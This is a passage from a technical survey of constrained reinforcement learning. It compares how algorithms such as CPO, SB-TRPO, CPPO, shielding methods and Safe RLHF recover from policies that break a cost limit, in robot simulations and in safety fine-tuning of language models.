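CPO and C-TRPO are usually safe, but outside Hopper they hardly do the task. A negative score in the Goal tasks means that the robot tends to move away from the goal, so a robot that stood still would do better. The safe reward is an odd measure here because an accident raises a negative score to 0. In recordings of Car Circle, CPO and C-TRPO move back and forth near the centre of the circle, where they can hardly break the limit but earn little reward. On Car Goal, they avoid the area that contains the goal. We would expect this behaviour from the two-state example.

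SB-TRPO learns all seven tasks to some degree, but it is much less safe in the Goal tasks. On Point Goal, 32% of its episodes include a violation and its average cost is 18, compared with 14% and 9.3 for CPO. On Hopper, SB-TRPO and CPO are about equal, and FOCOPS does slightly better than both, with a safe reward of 970 and no violations. On Swimmer, P3O gets almost twice SB-TRPO's safe reward, but only 88% of its episodes are safe.

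To explain why the results differ, Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each update and the reward gradient. On Car Circle, the updates of CPO and C-TRPO were mostly at 90° or more, so they left the reward unchanged or reduced it. CPO evidently spent much of its training in recovery. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly at 60° to 70°. They were further than CPO's from the direction of steepest cost reduction, but still well within 75° of it.

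A zero limit is even worse for C-TRPO, because its safety-aware trust region needs a positive margin d − C(π), and there is never any margin when d = 0. Its exit threshold, a fraction of d, is also 0, so recovery starts and ends at the same threshold. As a result, C-TRPO mostly takes the cost-only step.

Wagner and colleagues also ran four of the algorithms with a limit of 15. On Point Goal, this looser limit recovered most of what SB-TRPO gains. C-TRPO improved from −2.2 / 0.88 to 1.2 / 0.66, close to SB-TRPO, and RCPO, a multiplier method, reached 1.0 / 0.71. On Swimmer, however, C-TRPO with the same limit was safe in fewer than 1% of episodes. They estimate that learning needs an allowance of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks and well below 1 on the velocity and circle tasks. A designer would therefore have to find the right limit for each task, whereas β = 0.75 worked reasonably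 well on all seven.

Raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 made SB-TRPO's policies safer but reduced their reward. The results fell along a nearly straight line, with most of the other algorithms below it. The sweep did not include β = 1, which would have been the cleanest test of whether keeping some reward improvement causes the gains. Comparing SB-TRPO with CPO is a less clean test because the main version of SB-TRPO also estimates advantages from complete runs, without a learned value function, and uses 50 conjugate gradient iterations where CPO uses 15.

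The missing value function is probably not the explanation. With β = 0.8, a version of SB-TRPO that has a value function scored 1.7 / 0.69 on Point Goal, almost the same as the main version with β = 0.75. With β = 0.75, the version with a value function scored 5.0 / 0.51. Wagner and colleagues consider SB-TRPO not overly sensitive to β, but here raising β by 0.05 reduced this version's safe reward by two thirds. Leaving out the value function does make updates fast. Each took about 0.26 seconds on Point Goal, compared with 6.6 seconds for CPO.

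SB-TRPO also does not account for how close a safe policy is to becoming unsafe. When the estimated cost gradient is zero, it takes a full reward step. On Car Circle, policies that had nearly stopped violating the limit sometimes began violating it again for a while.

### Other ways to keep reward

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, adapt CPO to long-run averages of reward and cost, because discounting gives little weight to accidents far in the future. Their recovery step also combines the two gradients, but in fixed proportions:

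Δ = −√(2δ) · [ t · H⁻¹b / √(bᵀH⁻¹b) + (1 − t) · H⁻¹g / √(gᵀH⁻¹g) ]

with t between 0 and 1. At t = 1, this is CPO's recovery step. The stated aim is to keep the new policy's return as close as possible to the old one's. But the minus sign applies to both terms, so the second term moves against the reward gradient and lowers the return. The first author's later thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, prints the same formula. Agnihotri and colleagues themselves describe t = 0 as decreasing the reward, on the grounds that this also reduces violations in their environments.

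That can work when reward and cost rise together. In the two-action example, both terms are the same vector, so the printed formula gives CPO's step for every t. In general, though, the printed step is never better than CPO's to first order, because it lowers the cost by at most as much and the return by at least as much. If the second term had a plus sign, the step would be SB-TRPO's mixture with μ fixed at t, and the cost would not be guaranteed to fall.

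The experiments do not show which version is better. Agnihotri and colleagues write that t = 0.75 and t = 1 performed best across their tasks, but also that t = 1 does not lead to the best performance. With t = 0.75, ACPO earned 52.5% more average reward than CPO in one task where a simulated point gathers objects. But ACPO also differs from CPO in its objective and in how it estimates advantages, so the recovery step may have contributed little to that gain.

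The line search in the appendix creates another problem for a policy far above the limit. It accepts a recovery step only if the new policy satisfies the constraint, and otherwise makes no update. Taken literally, this rule would leave the policy unchanged, since recovery starts only when no policy in the trust region is predicted to meet the limit. The main text requires only approximate satisfaction of the constraint, so the code may use a looser test.

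*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (CPPO) protects the reward more directly. For each sampled action, CPPO considers the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Let v be the vector of these ratios minus 1. The predicted change in return is proportional to v · A, where A contains the advantages, and the predicted change in cost to v · A_C, where A_C contains the cost advantages. A limit on the length of v serves as the trust region. Recovery then has three cases:

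- If the direction that lowers the cost fastest does not lower the return, CPPO follows it.
- If that direction would lower the return but some other update meets the limit without doing so, CPPO minimises the cost among the updates that leave the return unchanged.
- If every update that meets the limit lowers the return, CPPO picks the one that lowers it least.

CPPO combines this with the switching margin mentioned earlier, so recovery continues until the cost is some way below the limit. It is unclear what CPPO does when no single update can bring the cost down to the limit, which is usual at the start of a long recovery.

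In the two-state example, the agent needs to learn to leave the return unchanged by holding x at 0.5 and lowering only y. This prevents the loss that cost-only recovery causes, but x doesn't rise until recovery ends, which may never happen if the limit is zero.

The table compares the predicted effects of one full-length update in the two-state example at x = y = 0.5. It gives the cost reduction as a share of the largest possible reduction, and the change in return as a share of the gain from a full reward step.

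| Update | Cost reduction | Change in return |
|---|---|---|
| CPO's recovery step | 100% | −58% |
| SB-TRPO's mixture, β = 0.75 | 75% | −33% |
| SB-TRPO's exact solution, β = 0.75 | 75% | +11% |
| CPPO's reward-preserving direction | 82% | 0% |
| ACPO's step as printed, t = 0.75 | 89% | −68% |
| The same with a plus sign on the reward term | 61% | −18% |

CPPO's direction is better than SB-TRPO's mixture on both counts here. The mixture can be better when reward and cost do not conflict, because CPPO then uses the whole update to reduce cost, while the mixture also takes a quarter of a reward step.

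The evidence for CPPO's recovery comes from five simulated tasks, where CPPO met the cost limit every time and CPO mostly exceeded it. Without the recovery update, CPPO earned more reward in a task where a point moves in a circle, but its cost rose to 15, well above the limit. Some form of recovery was therefore necessary, but the experiment had no version that only reduced cost, so it did not test whether preserving reward as well is better. CPPO also has no proof of convergence.

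PCRPO, a successor to CRPO, makes the switch between reward steps and cost steps less abrupt. According to Wagner and colleagues, it sometimes optimises both objectives at once by averaging the gradient that raises the return and the gradient that lowers the cost. If the gradients are more than 90° apart, it first removes from each the component that opposes the other. To first order, the average then improves both objectives.

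In the two-state example at x = y = 0.5, the reward gradient is (0.25, 0) in the log-odds of x and y, and the gradient that lowers the cost is (−0.125, −0.125). After the projections, they become (0.125, −0.125) and (0, −0.125), and their average is (0.0625, −0.125). So x rises from the first update while y falls. For a step of the same length, the cost falls about a third as fast as it would along the original cost-lowering gradient.

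When the gradients are directly opposed, both projected gradients are zero. This happens at p = 0.8 in the two-action example, where the policy would stay at four times the limit unless PCRPO used a cost-only step. The SB-TRPO experiments did not include PCRPO or CRPO because no public code was available, so there is no direct comparison between these ways of keeping some reward improvement.

### The price in violations

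If each update achieves only part of the possible cost reduction, the agent runs unsafe policies for longer. When each update achieves three quarters of the maximum, recovery takes roughly a third more updates and incurs roughly a third more excess cost. The two-action example fits this estimate. Wagner and colleagues set this issue aside by assuming that training takes place in simulation or a controlled environment, where accidents do no harm. On a physical robot, the extra violations would be a disadvantage of SB-TRPO.

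A designer might try to limit the harm by starting with β = 1, while the violations are at their worst, and lowering β later. In the two-state example, however, cost-only steps reduce x fastest when y is high, which is at the start of recovery. The agent would therefore have acquired most of its reluctance to enter the second state before β was lowered. With β below 1, it could still learn its way back, as the idealised theorem implies, but each update would also require runs in which accidents can happen.

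The conflict between reward and cost is therefore worth measuring before choosing β. The algorithm already has estimates of g and b, and one more product gives cos φ. A value near 1 means a lower β only delays recovery. A value near 0 means the policy can improve its return while it recovers, although the cost falls more slowly. A negative value means the reward step also lowers the cost, and if cos φ is below −β, SB-TRPO takes the full reward step.

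## Violations during learning against performance at the end

Wagner and colleagues can accept SB-TRPO's slower recovery because they assume that accidents in training do no harm. Accidents do cause harm if training takes place on the real system. A low final cost gives little information about how many occurred, because it describes only the last policy, while the cost of learning adds up over every policy the algorithm ran, including the worst ones.

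If the initial policy is infeasible, part of that total is unavoidable whatever the update rule. In the two-action example, a first batch of 100 runs at p = 0.8 incurs about 60 units of excess cost before any update. A smaller first batch would reduce this excess, but eliminating it requires repairing the policy elsewhere first or having another controller intervene.

### Measuring the harm

The common measures can rank the same two methods differently:

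- Cumulative cost is all the cost incurred in training. Dividing it by the number of environment steps gives the cost rate.
- Cumulative excess cost counts only the part above the limit, as the cost regret of Milosevic and colleagues does.
- Violation frequency is the share of epochs in which the average cost exceeds the limit. An epoch is one round of collecting data and updating the policy.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.
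- Reward preservation is the return after a recovery divided by the return before it.

CRPO, the rule that switches between reward steps and cost steps, recovers quickly with one of the two step sizes used earlier and slowly with the other. The table shows both recoveries over 1,000 updates from p = 0.8, with exact cost estimates and 100 runs before each update.

| | Large steps (α = 0.35) | Small steps (α = 0.035) |
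|---|---|---|
| Updates until the first feasible policy | 8 | 80 |
| Excess cost until then | 268 | 2,407 |
| Excess cost over all 1,000 updates | 3,075 | 2,463 |
| Violation frequency | 50% | 54% |
| Average time to safety, over all violations | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Highest cost after the first recovery | 0.257 | 0.201 |

During recovery, large steps cause a ninth as much harm as small steps. Afterwards they keep pushing the policy over the limit, and after about 780 updates their total harm exceeds that of the small steps. Using large steps until the policy is feasible and small ones from then on would reduce the total to about 330. Violation frequency differs little between the two runs because an excess of 0.001 counts the same as one of 0.6. The average time to safety obscures how long the first recovery takes, because it includes hundreds of later violations that last a single update.

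### Recovery times in the CSPO experiments

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO, their multiplier method with a correction for the slope of the cost, with other multiplier and first-order methods. They introduced three measures for the comparison: violation frequency, time to safety and reward preservation. Training lasted 500 epochs of 20,000 steps each. The table gives the average time to safety in epochs, followed by the number of violations.

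| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 / 66 | 4.1 / 116 | 7.1 / 112 | 6.5 / 144 |
| PointButton | 3.7 / 104 | 5.2 / 145 | 5.1 / 83 | 5.0 / 125 |
| CarGoal | 4.2 / 117 | 4.4 / 135 | 7.2 / 141 | 6.1 / 148 |
| CarButton | 4.5 / 116 | 5.0 / 142 | 11.8 / 214 | 12.3 / 108 |
| Ant | 5.2 / 123 | 4.6 / 139 | 14.0 / 122 | 8.9 / 135 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 / 101 | 4.2 / 135 | 9.7 / 140 | 6.5 / 124 |
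| HalfCheetah | 8.2 / 40 | 3.2 / 84 | 26.3 / 110 | 9.3 / 118 |
| Hopper | 2.3 / 13 | 3.0 / 129 | 20.7 / 83 | 9.5 / 114 |
| Swimmer | 4.4 / 20 | 5.2 / 25 | 8.7 / 28 | 12.8 / 116 |

The violation counts are probably numbers of epochs. If PPO-Lagrangian had 122 separate violations on Ant, averaging 14 epochs each, they would last about 1,700 epochs in total.

CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks, and APPO on the other three. CSPO's violation counts were less consistently low than described. It had the fewest violations on five tasks, but on Humanoid it had 101, compared with 79 for FOCOPS and 36 for CUP, another first-order method. Recovery time and violation count both matter because a method can do well on one and poorly on the other. On HalfCheetah, APPO recovered in less than half the time CSPO took but broke the limit in twice as many epochs.

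CSPO weakens its correction where the cost gradient is steep, to avoid overshooting. Belouadah and colleagues checked whether this explains its slower recoveries. On HalfCheetah, recovery took 7.5 epochs from the 30% of violating policies with the steepest cost gradients and 4.2 epochs from the 30% with the flattest. The pattern was the same on Ant and Humanoid.

Three epochs is quick in a simulator, but it means 60,000 steps above the limit. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second would take 50 minutes to complete those steps.

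These results provide little evidence about training from an infeasible start, because violation frequency excludes the first 30% of training (150 epochs, or 3 million steps). A policy that broke the limit throughout that period and then recovered could still score zero. It is unclear whether the violation counts in the table exclude the same epochs.

Reward preservation is also a better measure for small, late violations than for an infeasible initial policy. CSPO's values were between 0.96 and 1.01 on eight tasks, so its return hardly changed while it corrected a violation. In the two-action example, the best possible recovery lowers the return from 0.8 to 0.2, a ratio of only 0.25. The ratio may be meaningless for a random policy, whose return can be zero or negative. Cumulative excess cost from the first run onwards and the time taken by the first recovery are better measures for an infeasible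 start.

### Repair in a simulator

If a good simulator exists, recovery can be completed there, so that only the repaired policy runs on the real system. Any procedure covered so far can then be chosen on final performance alone. However, the simulator must not understate the cost. Suppose "fast" costs 1 in reality but 0.8 in the simulator. A policy that exactly meets the limit of 0.2 in simulation chooses "fast" with probability p = 0.25, so its real cost is 0.25, which exceeds the limit.

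A tighter limit in the simulator protects against a simulator error of known size. If the real cost is at most 1.25 times the simulated one, a simulated limit of 0.16 keeps the real cost within 0.2. If the simulator is exact, the policy gives up 0.04 of return for this protection. Confirming the result still requires live runs. By the Hoeffding bound used earlier, it takes about 740 runs to confirm that a policy with a true cost of 0.1 meets the limit of 0.2, but if the repair worked, those runs stay within the limit on average.

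A simulator can also supply examples of accidents. The planner of Liu and colleagues needs such examples, but they consider it unrealistic to collect them by having a real robot break the constraints repeatedly. They suggest training in simulation first, or on records of past accidents. They ran their experiments only in the Safety Gym simulator, so they did not test how well the result transfers to a robot.

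### Checking a policy in a learned model before running it

Without a simulator, the algorithm can learn a model from real data and repair the policy inside it. In the two-action example, the model is two averages, the cost of "fast" and the cost of "slow". The first batch at p = 0.8 provides about 80 samples of "fast" and 20 of "slow". The algorithm can then estimate the cost of every p and move directly to the p that meets the limit, so the excess stays near the unavoidable 60 units.

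Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2019), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, add a safety check to this idea. A Gaussian process predicts the next state together with a variance, which is larger where data are scarce. Their algorithm feeds each prediction into the next to get a distribution over states at every step of a run. It then estimates the probability that the whole run stays safe:

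Q = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_T

where qₜ is the probability that the state at step t is safe. The policy parameters maximise R + ξQ, where R is the predicted return and ξ is a weight on safety.

The real system runs the new policy only if Q exceeds a threshold, which is 0.9 in the plotted example. If Q is too low, the algorithm increases ξ and optimises the policy again inside the model. If Q is well above the threshold, it runs the policy and lowers ξ so that the next round emphasises reward more. Each real run adds data that improves the model.

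Multiplying the qₜ treats the steps as independent, which can make a policy look less safe than it is. If a car has a 5% chance of being in the danger zone and would stay there for three steps, the product is 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, which fails the check even though the true probability of a safe run, 0.95, would pass.

In the experiment, a car had to cross a junction by braking or accelerating while another car approached. Polymenakos and colleagues started from random controllers and repeated the training 48 times, each time allowing at most 15 interactions with the "real" system, which was itself a simulation. For comparison, they used the same kind of model with a fixed penalty for unsafe states and no check.

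| Method | Interactions | Collisions | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check, adaptive weight | 526 | 30 | 5.7% |
| Fixed weight 1 | 720 | 614 | 85% |
| Fixed weight 10 | 720 | 32 | 4.4% |
| Fixed weight 20 | 720 | 81 | 11% |

The check did not lead to fewer collisions per interaction than a well-chosen fixed weight. Its advantage is that the designer doesn't have to know the right weight. Finding that weight by trial and error on a real car would mean risking the 85%.

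The check cannot screen the first runs, because the algorithm has to collect data from them before any model exists. Later, the check's reliability depends on how accurately the model estimates its own uncertainty. The check can also block every candidate. In one of the 48 repetitions, the algorithm never found a policy that passed, so the car never ran. With two other formulas for the safety part of the objective, this happened in 4 and 6 of 32 repetitions. The system is then safe, but the policy is still infeasible. Polymenakos and colleagues expect the model to be the limiting factor in larger tasks.

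### Planning for the worst prediction

Liu and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with four or five neural networks, which cope better with many state variables. Their robust cross-entropy planner chooses sequences of actions by the constraint-first ranking described earlier. It averages the predicted reward over the networks, but for the cost it takes the worst prediction at each step:

predicted cost = Σₜ βᵗ · maxᵦ c(state predicted by network b)

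The cost c is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and β is a discount factor. Suppose three of four networks predict that a path misses an obstacle and the fourth predicts a collision. The average cost is 0.25, but the planner uses the worst case, which is 1, and rejects the path. A separate classifier learns from past data which states are unsafe.

The two planners in the comparison use the same learned models but subtract a large penalty from the reward instead of ranking by constraint first. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs.

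| Task | Robust planner | Cross-entropy with penalty | Random search with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point Goal 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car Goal 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car Goal 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

Since all three planners take the worst case over the same networks, the difference comes from how they rank sequences. Each round keeps the 12 best of 500 sequences. If only five are safe, the robust planner keeps only those five, while the cross-entropy planner with a penalty fills the other places with unsafe sequences and shifts its search towards them. The robust planner's reward was slightly lower.

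On Point Goal 1, the robust planner converged after about 10,000 steps, while TRPO with a multiplier needed 4 million. Liu and colleagues call the planner 40 times more efficient, but their step counts give a factor of 400.

A random policy took half of those 10,000 steps, with no protection. Liu and colleagues accept that some early violations are inevitable, because the classifier cannot recognise danger without examples of it. Taking the worst case helps only if at least one network predicts the danger, and networks trained on much the same data may all miss it. The planner also looks only eight steps ahead, so it can enter a situation from which no safe sequence exists. In that situation, it picks the sequences with the lowest discounted cost. With β = 0.4, a violation at the eighth step counts for less than 0.2% of an immediate one, so the planner tends to postpone the violation.

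### A backup controller that can always take over

A backup controller takes over near danger and returns the system to safety, so the agent can run an infeasible policy without incurring its full cost. The combination of policy and backup is then safe, but the policy alone may not be. Suppose a backup in the two-action example blocks "fast" three times out of four. At p = 0.8 the agent then incurs a cost of 0.2, which meets the limit, but without the backup the cost would return to 0.8.

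Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, start from a simple linear backup controller and an invariant set, which contains safe states that the system never leaves under that controller. Before each action, the shield predicts the states that would follow if the agent took that action and the backup controlled the next N steps. It allows the action only if the predicted states, including their margin of uncertainty, all stay safe and the last ones lie inside the invariant set; otherwise, the backup acts instead.

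This check makes no assumptions about the agent's policy, so the policy can start infeasible, but the run has to start inside the invariant set. If each check has an error probability of at most ε, a run of T steps stays safe with probability at least 1 − Tε. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is 90%. The proof also requires smooth dynamics, predictions that are close to normally distributed, and a Gaussian process with accurate error bars.

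The shielded agent learns inside the model, where it can explore freely. At the end of training, it was safe in every test on all ten tasks, with five training runs per task. CPO's safety probability ranged from 0.90 to 1, and PPO-Lagrangian broke the constraint every time on some tasks. The comparison favours the shield in one respect, because neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian had a backup controller.

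Those figures leave out early training, the period that matters most after an infeasible start. The model was not yet accurate, and the shield failed to prevent some violations. A designer could reduce these by running only the backup at first. The backup is assumed to be safe and would produce data for the model, but only about states near the invariant set.

A backup that is too weak is the harder failure. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Goodall and Belardinelli used a linear controller that balances the robot around a fixed pose. The shield intervened at every step, so the robot never fell, but the learned policy never controlled it. The return was exactly 1,000, the reward for staying upright. A larger invariant set would give the agent more freedom to act, but verifying one for a complex robot remains an open problem.

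### Learning from runs that the backup interrupts

When a backup controller takes over, some of the recorded actions are the backup's. PPO treats them all as coming from the policy it is updating, so it can credit the policy for a recovery made by the backup. The usual correction reweights each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two controllers, but a deterministic backup has no probability density over actions.

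Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, leave the backup's actions out of the gradient but keep their consequences:

∇J = E[ ( Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) over steps where the agent acted ) · return of the whole run ]

If the agent acts for two steps, the backup acts for the next two, and the robot still falls, the update counts the fall against the agent's two actions. The backup's two actions have no direct effect on the update. The formula is exact for the return of the policy and backup acting together, because changing θ does not change the backup. The practical PPO version adds the usual approximations.

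The agent acts while the robot is within a set distance of its upright pose, measured by height and tilt, and the backup acts outside that region. The region grows during training. The agent earns no reward while the backup is in control, which discourages it from relying on rescue. If a successful rescue takes 20 steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a state where the backup takes over is worth 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the state where the agent resumes. SafeExplorer also trains the agent to imitate the backup, but only on rescues that succeeded.

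Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with ten training runs each. PPO without a backup fell 255 times as often as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, 43 times as often on Ant and 21 times as often on Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot. SafeExplorer's final reward matched or exceeded PPO's.

The backup is unreliable on Ant, where 8.7% of rescues ended in a fall, over 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah. SafeExplorer still reached the reward threshold for success in all ten runs, while none of the five other methods reached it in any run. Imitation matters most when the backup is unreliable, because the agent has to learn to cope without it. Adding imitation raised the reward by 2,524 on Ant and slightly lowered it on HalfCheetah, where the backup rarely fails.

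An unreliable backup can also undo the benefit, because a cautious safe region triggers the backup far more often than the robot would have fallen. If the backup fails 8.7% of the time, it no longer reduces falls once it takes over about 11.5 times for every fall that would have happened without it. A designer should therefore measure the failure rate from the states where the backup will take over, not only from easy ones.

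The fall counts also exclude any falls during the backup's training. In these experiments the backup was another learned policy, which practised standing up from widely varied positions and presumably fell often. For real hardware, that training would have to take place in a simulator. Daneshmand and colleagues expect the backup to stay active after the main policy is trained. They bound the change in return, but not in falls, if the backup were removed. With γ = 0.99, this bound is informative only if the main policy alone would spend less than 1% of its time outside the safe region.

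### Choosing a procedure

The experiments behind these procedures use different tasks, limits and starting policies, so they do not give a single ranking. The choice of procedure depends mainly on which assumptions hold, and the table suggests what to try first. A positive limit allows some average cost, and "live" means the agent has to learn on the real system.

| System | Limit | Constraints | Samples | Procedure | What it needs |
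|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Positive | One | Cheap | CSPO or C-TRPO | A good estimate of the cost gradient |
| Simulator | Positive | Several | Cheap | P3O or CRPO | For P3O, a large enough penalty weight; for CRPO, accurate costs near each limit |
| Simulator | Positive, on events over a whole run | One | Cheap | CCE | A policy with few parameters |
| Simulator | Zero | One | Cheap | SB-TRPO | Tolerance for some remaining violations |
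| Live, with a simulator available | Either | One or several | Expensive | Repair in simulation under a tighter limit, then confirm live | A simulator whose error is smaller than the margin |
| Live | Positive | One or several | Expensive | LB-SGD, starting from a known safe policy | That policy, with some margin, and many runs |
| Live | Small chance of failure | One or several | Expensive | Gaussian-process policy search | Few state variables and safe initial data |
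| Live | Zero | One or several | Expensive | Robust cross-entropy planning | Examples of unsafe states from logs or a simulator |
| Live | Zero | One or several | Either | Shielding or SafeExplorer | A backup that works wherever it takes over |
| Live, with none of these aids | Positive | One | Expensive | Large recovery steps and small batches, then small steps near the limit | Acceptance of the early violations |

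## Recovering feasibility when fine-tuning language models

A language model that has learned to follow instructions but not to decline harmful ones can start safety training far above any reasonable limit on harm. Developers can train it on collected prompts before anyone uses it, so harmful responses during training do little damage and the final policy matters most. But the usual training objective penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, even though that model exceeds the limit. The robot tasks did not have this difficulty.

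### A reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns to give responses that the reward model scores highly. A single score works badly when the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer, where a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but less safe.

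Constrained RLHF therefore trains a second model, the cost model, to score harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the problem as

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, r and c are the scores of the reward and cost models, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the starting model. The whole response counts as a single action, so there is no discounting. The KL penalty, with weight β, helps the model keep its general abilities and makes it harder for the policy to exploit errors in the reward model.

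Because the reference model stays fixed, this penalty depends on the policy's total distance from it. CPO's trust region instead moves with the policy, so many small updates can take the policy as far as necessary.

### How the starting model pulls the policy back

Suppose a model answers a prompt with either a harmful or a harmless response. The harmful one has reward 1 and cost 1, and the harmless one has reward 0 and cost 0. The starting model gives the harmful response with probability 0.6, and the limit is 0.3. If p is the new probability of the harmful response, the KL divergence from the starting model is

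p · ln(p/0.6) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/0.4)

At p = 0.3 this comes to 0.184 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, and is larger for every smaller p. So every feasible policy has a KL divergence of at least 0.184 nats from the initial policy. A hard cap of 0.1 nats would keep p above about 0.38 and make the problem infeasible.

With a penalty instead of a cap, feasible policies remain available, but the multiplier has to be higher. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the best policy for a fixed multiplier λ. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp((r − λc)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, the odds of the harmful response become

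p/(1 − p) = 1.5 · e^((1 − λ)/β)

With β = 0.1, the policy meets the limit at λ ≈ 1.125. Without the KL penalty, the correct multiplier would be 1, so the other 0.125 offsets the penalty's pull towards the starting model. At λ = 1, reward and cost cancel, and the penalty keeps the policy at p = 0.6, twice the limit. This extra 0.125 is proportional to β, so β = 1 would require a multiplier of 2.25. If β were 0.1 but the starting model gave the harmful response only 10% of the time, a multiplier of 0.865 would be enough, because the penalty would then pull the policy towards safety.

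The KL term's pull toward the starting model is zero at that model and grows as the policy moves away, so it hardly affects the first updates and matters most near the limit. A fixed exact penalty with weight 1.1 would enforce the limit without the KL term, but with the KL term the policy stops at p ≈ 0.36.

Training in rounds can remove much of the pull if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. With the same weight of 1.1, a second round starting from 0.36 reaches the limit. But the penalty then no longer keeps the policy close to the original model, so small losses of general ability can add up.

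### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues describe Safe RLHF as the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. They started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, partly because it gives both harmless and harmful responses to the same prompts.

Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The cost model was trained on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels to score harmful responses above 0 and harmless ones below 0. The language model was then trained with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier.

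Dai and colleagues ran the whole process three times. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses, and added them to the training set. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human evaluators also judged the final model more helpful.

The starting model, Alpaca-7B, was clearly unsafe, but its share of harmful responses doesn't show whether it was formally infeasible. The constraint applies to the average cost score plus an adjustable constant. Alpaca-7B's scores fell almost evenly on both sides of 0, so its average may have been only slightly above the limit, or even below it.

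Dai and colleagues also trained models with a fixed weight on the cost, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. High and low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the intermediate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier. These fixed weights penalised cost even when the policy was feasible, so the comparison does not cover exact penalties, which are zero when the cost is within the limit.

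### Faults in the cost model

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. It gave a harmless list of ways to kill time at an airport a score of 0.586, while their own cost model gave it 0.018 on the same scale. On 1,000 labelled responses from the Safe RLHF test data, the old cost model caught all 534 unsafe responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. A new model trained on the same data flagged 22 safe responses and missed 8 unsafe ones.

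The old model's accuracy is 58% by those figures, whereas Dai and colleagues reported 85% to 96% for their cost models on their own tests. The difference is too large to be due to chance. The two groups may have tested different versions or converted the scores to verdicts differently, so the exact rate of false alarms is uncertain.

Pandit and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the false alarms. K responses to a prompt yield K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K safety labels. They argue that the comparisons can therefore outweigh the labels and give a safe response a positive cost merely because another response is safer. In their example, this happens with about five responses.

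But the loss in Dai and colleagues' paper includes the safety labels of both responses in every comparison, so the labels' influence grows as fast as the comparisons' influence. With this loss, if the safer response in the same example is fixed at −0.9, the other scores −0.45, which is correctly on the safe side. The false alarms are better evidence against the cost model than this argument is.

### A fixed penalty in place of the multiplier

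Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF) replaces both the cost model and the multiplier. Its cost model is LLaMA-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, and it scores each response between 0 and 1. The policy again starts from Alpaca-7B and is trained with P3O's exact penalty at a fixed weight of λ = 20, plus the usual KL penalty. The exact penalty applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit d.

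The fixed penalty is closely related to the multiplier method. If λ always takes the value between 0 and 20 that is worst for the policy, it is 20 when the policy exceeds the limit and 0 when the policy is below it, which gives the same objective as the fixed penalty. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* that such a worst-case problem is equivalent to the constrained one if some policy is strictly feasible and the allowed range of λ includes a correct multiplier. In the two-response example, the range would have to include 1.125.

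Pandit and colleagues prove that the best penalised policy earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy and exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. The theorem allows negative rewards, but the proof assumes there are none. If rewards can be negative, λ has to be twice as large. Even with non-negative rewards, λ = 20 keeps the excess below 0.1 only if no reward is above 2. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty and assumes that training finds the best policy, so it does not establish that an infeasible model will recover.

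In a further experiment, Pandit and colleagues separated the two changes by training a policy with each combination of cost model and objective. Human evaluators judged each policy's responses to the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public test of attempts to elicit harmful answers.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
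| CS-RLHF | Multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Each change helped on its own, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. With 200 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of 2 to 4 points, so the order of the two middle rows is uncertain. The choice of λ also matters. In a separate test with λ = 30, every response was within the safe region according to the cost model, but many had low reward.

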